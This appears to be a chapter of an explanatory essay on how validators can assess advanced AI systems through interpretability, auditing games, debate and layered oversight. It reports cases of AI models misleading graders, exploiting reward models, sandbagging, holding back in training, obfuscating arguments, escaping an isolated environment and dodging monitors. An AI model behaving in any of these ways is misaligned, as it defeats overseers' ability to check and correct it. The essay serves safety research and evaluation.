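A checker lets people accept a result that none of them understands, and theoretical computer scientists have already had to decide how to treat such results. STOC is one of the field's leading conferences, and its *Explaining the New Policies* sets out new rules for 2027. It says AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years, and received 1,665, according to STOC's public list.

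Each author may now appear on at most five submissions, and the papers and their authors' names are public. All authors must be human and take responsibility for the paper, though they may use AI if they disclose it. They must also submit a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the work on camera. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allows reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering the paper's technical merits. A correct proof of an important theorem could therefore be rejected because its authors can't explain it.

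That rule is reasonable for a conference, where people come to learn from one another and ask questions, but validators can be less strict. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the company's staff take responsibility for the correctness of proofs whose arguments an AI system generated. If a checker has verified the proofs, they can reasonably do this even though the ideas weren't theirs, and a regulator could accept a proof about a braking system on the same basis.

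But a proof is more useful to validators if someone understands it. People who have studied the argument know which assumptions each part depends on, so they can tell what will still hold when conditions change. After OpenAI released its faster way to multiply matrices, several mathematicians found their own proofs of the result, and three of them showed that this kind of argument can't produce an exponent below 9/4. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the result to other researchers. Without this kind of work, validators need a new proof whenever the system or its surroundings change, and each time they have to judge whether it proves the right statement.

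People also notice bad specifications by reading proofs. Anyone who reads the one-line proof for the sorting program will see that it works only because the list is empty. If a proof has 592 modules and nobody can follow it, a similar mistake could go unnoticed unless someone thinks to look for it in the statement.

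## Interpretability

Even without a formal definition of scheming, researchers can look for signs of it inside a network. Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to learn what information it uses and how it produces its behaviour. This matters to validators because a safe model and one that only acts safe can give the same answers in every test while working differently inside.

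Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, and the model then does badly on questions about it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines the internals of models that had supposedly unlearned facts about hacking. Most of the unlearning methods tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A validator with only the test scores could have accepted a false argument that the model lacked the dangerous capability.

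### Written reasoning

The easiest evidence to read is the reasoning that many models write before they answer. A person or another AI model can check it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to falsify a log. This works only if the important thinking appears in the text, and newer models can do more of it without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

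Someone who reads only a model's output can miss why it acted as it did. During training, Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, had to complete a task without using macros (shortcuts that run several commands at once). It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its program, but nothing it wrote explained why. When researchers translated its internal activity into text, the translation described the line as a way to mislead whoever was grading the task.

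### Probes

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called an activation. A probe is a simple classifier that reads an activation and gives a score for one concept, such as deception.

To build a deception probe, researchers run the model on statements they have labelled true or false and record the activations. They then choose a weight for each number so that false statements get high scores and true ones get low scores. If h₁, h₂ and so on up to h_d are the numbers in an activation, the score is

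w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b,

where the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The probe raises an alarm if the score is above a chosen threshold. This takes so little computing that developers could run probes on a model's work all the time.

To train a probe, researchers have to know which concept they want to detect and have examples of it that they can label correctly. A probe meant to detect deception learns whatever separates those examples, which may not be deception. If the false statements happen to contain more negations than the true ones, the probe may partly detect negation.

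### Features and neurons

Researchers who don't know what to look for can break an activation into simpler parts, called features. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large set of fixed patterns d₁, d₂ and so on up to d_k. It rebuilds each activation h as a sum of these patterns:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_k d_k.

Each f is the strength of one feature. Training makes the sum as accurate as possible while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero for each token. A person or an AI model then names each feature by looking at the passages where it is strongest. Researchers can also trace how features affect one another and the model's answer.

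*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a case that looked like dishonesty. Testers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Tracing its features showed that it had worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and had relied on this more than on the tool. The researchers found signs that it registered the discrepancy when it gave its answer, but no sign that it had planned to deceive. A validator who saw only the answer couldn't have told whether the model had noticed the discrepancy or planned to deceive.

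Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons, the network's basic units, seemed to respond to unrelated things. Studies from 2026 suggest that neurons are much easier to interpret than they seemed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons can describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of neurons in one open model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and that 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the exact figures depend on what counts as one job.

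Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, supported this in November with experiments that switched neurons off or moved the neurons' outputs to other layers. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds to two inputs with little in common, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the name "John" for both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

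This means validators could study the model itself instead of a second network that only approximates it, but they would still have to work out what many neurons do together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many as the smallest, so validators of a larger model have more to follow even if each neuron is clear.

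### Translating activity into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method describes activations in words rather than with a fixed list of features. They start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy receives a single activation and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, and teaches the second to reconstruct activations better. As Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation really means, so the researchers can't check the description directly and use the reconstruction as a substitute.

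They measure its quality by

1 − (average squared error / average squared error from always guessing the mean activation).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested scored 0.6 to 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variation is missing from the reconstruction. The missing part may be unimportant or may include what a validator most needs to know.

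The descriptions have already helped with real faults. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, as if the model had decided that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

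The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean royal records, one included a source that was not in the text. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur over several tokens are more likely to be true. But the researchers established this by checking claims about the text against the text itself. There is nothing similar against which to check a claim that the model wants to mislead a grader.

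Researchers can test such a claim indirectly by changing the model's activity. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the description, calculated how this changed the activation reconstructed from it, and added the difference to the model's real activity. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, which is good evidence that the description reflected something the model was using. A similar edit to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

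### Auditing games

Researchers also need to know whether these tools help people find hidden problems. In an auditing game, one group plants a problem in a model and another group, which doesn't know what it is, tries to find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential game of this kind in 2025. They gave a model documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, reward models were said to give higher scores to recipes that included chocolate and lower scores to answers that told people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. To succeed, auditors had to find that the model's odd behaviours shared one aim, which was to get high scores from reward models.

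Three of four human teams found the aim. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, their success had depended crucially on access to the training data, which included the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with AI agents. Agents that could read translated activity sometimes found the aim without the training data, while a sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help. The autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. Translations from a later layer mentioned individual biases but never the aim that connected them, so an auditor who read only that layer would probably have missed it.

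#### A larger set of planted problems

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests or flattering every user. They trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

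The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58% without looking inside the model. It had another AI model write many varied openings, which the target then continued as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools that read or changed internal activity helped with some models but did worse than the best conversational tools. The average success rate across all tools was 22% on the hardest group of models.

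Some internal tools produced the right evidence, but the agent failed to use it. When a model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers, the sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and missed the cheating. The autoencoder's features did help in another case, where the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder and 1 of 16 without it.

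#### A game the auditors lost

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set a harder problem. Their red team trained five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were honest decoys with distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the models that were hiding their abilities. It caught one, missed the other and accused all three honest models. That made one correct classification out of five, while tossing a coin for each model would average 2.5.

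In the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, reading the models' answers failed to expose the sandbaggers because the red team had trained them to imitate a weaker model very closely. Deception probes did better and correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tests. But the probes also flagged decoys because of their habits, so the team no longer knew which results to trust.

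The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training a sandbagger on one correct example from a test restored its full performance on that test. However, the same training improved some honest models, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Developers may therefore be able to remove sandbagging without identifying the sandbaggers, if they can write a correct example of the task.

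### What a clean audit is worth

Validators can apply Bayes' rule to an audit, as they would to a test, if they know its hit rate (the chance that it finds a hidden aim when there is one) and its false-alarm rate (the chance that it reports one when there isn't).

Suppose validators think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim. Their audit has a hit rate of 58%, the best result in AuditBench, and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If it finds nothing, the probability of a hidden aim is

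(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 0.05.

A clean audit therefore lowers the probability of a hidden aim from 10% to 5%. With the 22% hit rate from the hardest models, it would lower the probability only to about 9%. The hit rate would have to be above about 92% for a clean audit to lower the probability below 1%. If the audit with the 58% hit rate reports a hidden aim, the probability rises to about 39%, which is a strong reason to delay deployment and investigate.

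The 10% false-alarm rate is an assumption. AuditBench can't be used to estimate it because all its models have a planted behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses. In Taylor and colleagues' game, the auditors at first accused all three honest models. Those models were deliberately confusing, so the result doesn't give a false-alarm rate for ordinary models, but it shows that a high hit rate alone would not make an accusation informative.

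Neither rate was measured on models whose hidden aims arose naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that researchers usually plant behaviours through narrow extra training, and that it is unclear whether tools that help find planted behaviours also help find natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues think planted behaviours may be easier to find, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of the network. In the sandbagging game, a model that decided for itself to sandbag might be easier to catch, because its reasoning might reveal the decision. But it might also be harder to catch, because it might adapt to resist the auditors' training, which the planted sandbaggers did not do.

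### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

Validators can also change a model's internal activity during a test. If they can find the part that represents "this is a test", they can weaken it and see whether the model behaves differently.

To find it, Anthropic's researchers gave Opus 4.6 a prompt saying that it was undergoing testing and a matched prompt that didn't say so. They subtracted the second set of activations from the first, which gave a direction, v, for each layer. While the model worked on a task, they replaced each activation h with

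h + αv.

A positive α should make the model more likely to suspect a test, and a negative α should make it less likely. The change was kept to about a tenth of the typical activation size because this generally left the model coherent.

In one experiment, signs of suspicion in the translated activity rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations. In the audit before Opus 4.6's release, the researchers also suppressed the signal in nine alignment tests. Six showed almost no suspicion to begin with. In the other three, both written and unwritten suspicion fell steadily as the suppression got stronger. Anthropic had used the same approach on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, points out that this simple method worked better on that model than more complicated ones (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*).

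These experiments show that researchers can change how much suspicion their tools detect. It is harder to establish whether the model would behave worse if it believed the situation was real, which is what validators want to know. If its behaviour stays the same under suppression, the model may behave well whether or not anyone is testing it, or some of its suspicion may remain. The tools can't tell which is true, because they sometimes miss suspicion even when the model writes it down. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the translations showed less suspicion than the model had written down. They covered only 50 tokens of a long answer, but even the translations of tokens right beside the written suspicion often missed it.

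Worse behaviour would also be ambiguous, since changing a model's activity can create problems that weren't there. In AuditBench, steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3% as it followed false leads. Testers can partly control for this by adding a random direction of the same size for comparison. If the model misbehaves only when they suppress its test awareness, that awareness was probably preventing the misbehaviour.

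Even completely suppressing a model's suspicion that it is being tested would not rule out a treacherous turn, because the model may still be waiting to defect until it can succeed.

### Readers who know less than the system

Interpretability could be especially useful when a system is smarter than its validators, because they may not need to understand its work to recognise something wrong in how it was done. Biologists might be unable to judge a new protein but still be alarmed if a reliable probe showed that the system represented its own safety report as false. People share concepts such as "false", "test" and "grader" with the system, however far ahead it is in biology.

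But those concepts become harder to read reliably as the gap between the system and its validators grows. Researchers train a deception probe on statements they can label themselves, then use it on statements they can't. Without labels for the second set, which is why they need the probe, they can't confirm that it still works. A system may also do harm without representing its plan as deceptive, as people can when they have convinced themselves that what they are doing is right.

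A stronger system might use concepts that the people interpreting it lack. If a feature is active only for certain protein designs and no biologist can see what they have in common, nobody can give it a useful name. A translation into text will probably use the nearest human concept instead, and may sound convincing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that a model may be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with a secret trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to name the trigger, even though methods that study the network's mechanisms can detect it.

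The translator in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method began as a copy of the system, so it is at least as capable. This helps with difficult concepts, but people then have to rely on what the copy writes. The researchers argue that the copy may be honest even if the original is not, because its training rewards complete descriptions. That is a reasonable hope, but a description can omit a small, important part of an activation and still allow a good reconstruction, so the reward protects only weakly against such omissions.

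The volume of text is another limit. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every activation from one layer over 10,000 tokens of work produces about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer stretches of work. Agents that work for days write far more than 10,000 tokens, so auditors have to choose which parts to read. A system that understood the monitoring might do its most suspicious thinking in the parts they don't read.

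Developers can spoil a probe by using it in training, because the model may learn to avoid setting it off instead of becoming more honest. A probe kept out of training gives better evidence, but only until developers start choosing the training methods that set it off least.

### From full understanding to monitoring

In 2025, Amodei argued that people should learn to understand powerful models before having to depend on them, and hoped for something like a brain scan that would reveal a model's faults. According to Longterm Wiki, Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

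Nanda was more doubtful. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a post from the same year, Nanda argues that the tools are too error-prone to give high confidence that a model isn't deceptive, but are still worth having as one safeguard among several. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* lists the post among the main critiques of efforts to explain networks completely. That December, Nanda's team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on safety problems. The team now judges its methods by whether they help with measurable tasks.

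Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction. It used to mainly try to fully understand how models work, but in December 2026, Lindsey announced that it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate model activity into text are already the basis for monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

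The auditing games support Nanda's caution about reliability. The findings about neurons give some reason to think Amodei's goal is achievable, but no one has yet shown that readable neurons let validators detect a high proportion of hidden aims. For now, the tools are better at explaining a known problem than at showing that a model has none. Lindsey's team increasingly uses them to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by models on real people and systems, often to learn what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Investigators can check a misleading translation against the records of what happened, but validators who get a clean result before deployment have no incident to check it against.

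## AI systems as validators

Validators who can't judge a system's work or reliably read its internals could use another AI system to do so. Developers already use AI on a small scale to score tests and monitor agents. But when an AI system checks work that people can't check themselves, they can't easily check its verdicts either, so they have to decide whether to believe them.

### How a novice can choose an expert

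In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how someone who knows too little about a subject to have a useful opinion can reasonably trust one expert over another. He listed five kinds of evidence such a person might have: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

The arguments are of limited help to a novice, who usually can't tell whether the technical premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks a novice can still learn from watching two experts argue, because an expert who answers every objection probably knows more than one who repeatedly fails to. But quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of knowledge, because skilled debaters can sound better informed than they are. This problem is worse with language models, which write fluently even about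 subjects they get wrong.

Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors did. A reader needs no medical knowledge to see a reason for caution. Validators can similarly ask who trained an AI adviser, what its training rewarded and whether it is assessing a copy of itself. Finding out whether the adviser has aims that nobody intended is much harder.

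Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence, because anyone may later be able to judge a claim that only experts can judge today. In 2001, few people could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see for themselves. An astronomer who is repeatedly right about eclipses earns trust about the next one. An AI adviser can earn trust in the same way on questions whose answers become known soon enough. But if the question is whether a more powerful system is safe to deploy, people may discover that the answer was wrong only through a disaster.

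*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique of Goldman, describes two ways for a novice to choose between experts who disagree: assess the issue directly, or assess how reliable the experts are. Goldman chose to assess reliability because experts know so much more than novices. AI researchers have tried to make it possible for novices to assess the issue directly by having the experts reduce their disagreement to something a novice can judge.

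### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debating where a human judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to check how long the passport service takes, rather than compare everything about the two places. If Alice has no good reply, she loses.

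This works only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Irving and colleagues put it. They say experiments must settle whether that is true in any particular setting.

They also proved a theorem about how much a weak judge could achieve with perfect debaters. Suppose the judge is a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without help, H can answer only fairly easy questions. If one system proposes an answer and H checks it, H can handle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. In a debate, the answer to a question q is yes if

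∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = yes.

In words, Alice can choose an opening statement x₁ and then answer whatever Bob replies at each turn, so that the judge finally says yes. If the number of statements can also grow polynomially, debate can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, Alice might claim to know how many prime numbers are below a billion. No judge could check them all by hand. But Alice also has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and the judge can confirm that the two counts add up. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong. Bob points to a wrong half, and Alice has to divide it in the same way. After about 30 divisions, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

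The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. In their only experiment, the judge was a simple program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal. The agents could choose misleading pixels, but they couldn't lie about what a pixel showed. When debaters discuss a company's finances or a new protein, the judge may have no facts as reliable as those pixels.

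### Arguments too tangled to refute

Debate seems well suited to checking software. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine one system writing a large change to a program and another reviewing it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value. The writer traces the calculation, and the dispute narrows to one call to a software library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. A person can check the version number without understanding the rest of the program.

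But a dishonest debater can make the dispute impossible to narrow. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many smaller but difficult claims. The opponent may know that one of them is false but be unable to tell which, so they can't point the judge to the mistake. Debaters arrived at this tactic without anyone planning it, which suggests that AI systems might learn it too.

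One remedy is to make debaters write out their whole argument in a form that people can judge. The software's author would then have to explain every part of the software in enough detail to answer any plausible objection. This would use up most of the time that debate was meant to save.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change who has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, only gives each a probability. The prover then has to pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither system can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

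As a simplified example, suppose an argument needs 100 steps to be true and exactly one is false, but neither system knows which. Under the old rules, the honest debater has to name the false step and will usually fail. Under the new ones, the estimator can give every step a probability of 99%. If the prover picks a step at random and says that its probability is too low, it will be right by a little 99 times in 100 and wrong by a lot once, so on average it gains nothing. If the steps were independent, the chance of all 100 being true would be

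0.99^100 ≈ 0.37,

which is too low to accept the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power than the prover. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. The 100-step argument isn't stable. If the estimator raised its probability for each step from 99% to 99.9%, the chance of all of them being true would rise from 37% to 90%, and no human judge can reliably tell 99% from 99.9%. An honest prover would do better to offer many overlapping tests of the software, so that its case holds even if the estimator doubts any one of them.

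The method therefore rejects some true claims. This is the better error for validators to make, because they may lose a useful system but won't approve a dangerous one on an argument too delicate to judge. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong until three of its authors found and fixed the error. Anyone who relies on the guarantee has to check its proof as carefully as any other part of a safety case.

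### A safety case based on debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show to justify deploying a system trained this way. They consider an AI system, slightly better than people, that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by inventing results. One copy advises researchers but can't run code. Another works in a datacentre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours, and produces something like a research paper that would take people one or two weeks. The developers then reset the datacentre.

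The case has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A system that plays this well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small in use, because the developers keep subjecting the system's answers to debate and training it on the results.
4. In this setting, so few errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

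The claim about training fails if the system holds back. Suppose it could raise a very effective objection but never does, to keep people from learning of it. Training then never rewards that objection, and the system's score stops rising, just as it would if there were nothing left to learn. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues say they don't currently know how to rule it out and call this a major gap. They suggest freezing one debater and training its opponent further. If the frozen debater's score barely falls, it probably wasn't holding back. But both debaters are versions of the same system, so the opponent might be holding back too.

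The claim about correct answers depends on the people whose judgements guide the training. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out, but if people consistently fall for a certain kind of bad argument, training will reward the system for using it. An argument can also use a word in different senses in two places, and a judge who sees only one place won't notice.

To assess the harm from the remaining errors, Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which all the errors are part of one plan. If the agent takes 10,000 actions between resets and 1 in 1,000 is wrong, a hostile system can take about ten harmful actions. That is safe enough if serious sabotage takes a hundred, but not if one action can cause a catastrophe. The sketch therefore covers only work in which individual errors do little damage and developers can retrain the system before many accumulate. It also depends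 on the datacentre staying sealed, and OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment in July 2026.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind. Their sketch is still useful because it shows developers which missing results matter most.

### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

Validators can't use a theorem about perfect debaters to estimate how often a real judge will be fooled. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* with four games between language models. In each game, one model, the Houdini, tries to get past another, the Guard, which tries to catch or stop it.

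In Mafia, five villagers try to work out through discussion which other player is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, the Guard judges an argument between two Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspects programs for faults the Houdini has hidden in them. In Wargames, a monitor tries to prevent an AI system from escaping from a fictional company, while a third model narrates what happens.

Engels and colleagues rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

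1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Each model had separate ratings as a Guard, which tries to catch deception, and as a Houdini, which tries to deceive. A Guard and a Houdini with equal ratings have even odds of winning, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 1 game in 11. The researchers compared both ratings with the model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, because as models get better in general, they may improve faster at catching deception than at deceiving, or the reverse.

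Engels and colleagues estimated that when the Houdini's general rating is 400 points higher than the Guard's, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is hardly better than no oversight, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The estimates fall further as the gap widens.

Some trends were more encouraging. Better models were better judges of debates but no better at misleading the judge, and in Mafia, detection improved faster than deception. In Backdoor Code, however, the attackers gained more, mainly because better models more often wrote hidden faults that worked, though those faults were no harder to spot.

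#### Chains of overseers

These estimates already include any benefit from dividing the gap into steps. A trusted model oversees one slightly stronger than itself. If that succeeds, the stronger model oversees the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances for each step.

To see how this can help, suppose the trusted model is 800 points weaker than the system people want to oversee. Suppose also that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability, and that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. In a single step, the Guard is effectively 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time. With four steps, each Guard is 200 points ahead and succeeds 76% of the time, so the chance for the whole chain is

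0.76⁴ ≈ 0.33.

With eight steps, each Guard succeeds 85% of the time, but all eight succeed only about 27% of the time. If Guards had no advantage at equal ability, a single step would be best.

A chain can therefore improve poor odds considerably without making them good. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the results for chains from those. The calculation assumes the steps are independent, but an overseer that misses a problem may pass it on to its successor. The Houdinis also deceived because they were instructed to, and the models tested are now well behind the best. The exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but developers can use the method to measure their own.

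#### Experiments on debate

Michael, Khan, Kenton and their colleagues compared debate with a simpler arrangement, in which a judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with the single adviser than with debate, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). When the adviser was a person, judges often went wrong because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. Most people who use AI advice at work also consult a single model, with no opponent to point out what it left out.

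Buhl and colleagues point out that the benefits of debate have appeared mainly when the debaters had information the judge lacked, such as a text that only they could read. A debater can help such a judge by quoting the right passage. When debaters and judge had much the same information, the benefits largely disappeared. Validators of a very capable system may have all the information and still not understand it, and the evidence that debate helps is weakest in that case, which is the most relevant one here.

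*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate helped human judges, especially less confident ones. Among AI judges, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%. Neither result is strong evidence alone, since chance would produce changes this large about 4% and 7% of the time, respectively, if debate made no difference. In most settings, though, the AI judges showed no gains comparable to those of the human judges. This is a problem for plans in which people train an AI judge to stand in for them, because a debate that would have corrected the person may mislead the AI.

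*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to AI judges. It studies weak judges that score a stronger model's answers during training and also hear from a critic. It cites an earlier finding that larger models produce work that is harder to criticise but are also better critics. Debate can remain effective as systems become more capable only if their skill as critics grows at least as fast as their skill at hiding mistakes.

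### Faults that validators share

Validators might hope to make up for the weaknesses of one AI judge by consulting several. Goldman showed with Bayes' rule when agreement between experts adds anything. If reviewers X and Y both approve a system, their approvals multiply the odds that it is safe by

[P(X approves | safe) / P(X approves | unsafe)] × [P(Y approves | X approves, safe) / P(Y approves | X approves, unsafe)].

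If Y always repeats X, the second fraction is 1 and Y's approval is worthless. Y's approval is also worthless if Y sometimes disagrees but agrees with X equally often whether X is right or wrong.

Suppose validators think a system has a 50% chance of being unsafe, and each reviewer approves 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. One approval lowers the chance that the system is unsafe to 18%. A second, independent approval lowers it to 5%. But if the second reviewer approves half of the unsafe systems that the first approved, two approvals lower it only to 11%. And if one unsafe system in ten has a flaw that no reviewer can recognise, the chance stays above 9% however many reviewers approve.

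Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment shows how reviewers could share a flaw without any contact. Students at two universities wrote the 27 programs separately, and most of the programs were very reliable. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of a million test inputs, because some students had made mistakes in the same difficult places.

AI models have much more in common than those programs did. Developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods, and sometimes train one model on another's output. A mistake common in that text may appear in all of them. Knight and Leveson's result doesn't show how often current models fail together, but it is a strong reason not to assume that they fail independently. Copies of one model are the extreme case. A thousand copies can search more places than one can, but if none can recognise a certain flaw, their agreement is not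 evidence that the flaw is absent.

A second model still helps if it sometimes catches errors that the first one misses. Validators can estimate how often this happens by giving both models work with known mistakes, though this won't reveal blind spots that people share with the models. They can also have the models check the work in different ways. Goldman points out that a second expert who has run a separate experiment adds more than one who has only heard the first expert's conclusion. Similarly, a model that redoes the analysis from the raw data is more useful than one that rereads the report.

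#### Underperformance on safety research

An AI validator may be able to find a flaw but not try hard to find it. OpenAI's o3 sometimes underperformed in a test where a high score would have blocked its own deployment, and a model could do the same when it checks another system. It might even have a well-meant reason. For example, a model with ethical doubts about a safety project that involves teaching other models to evade monitors might quietly do poor work instead of refusing. Whatever the reason, validators could mistake its poor search for a thorough one.

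Developers could check for poor effort on safety research by giving a model the same coding problems in two versions, one presented as safety research and the other as research to make models more capable. Suppose the model solves 20% of the problems in the safety version and 30% in the other. Someone who saw only the 20% would probably conclude that the problems were hard. But the comparison requires work that people can grade, so it can't reveal poor effort on safety questions whose answers they can't judge.

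Developers would also have to repeat the comparison for each new model, because further training could change how hard a model tries. If many copies of a model share the same doubts, having them check one another's work may not help.

### Deference to AI advisers

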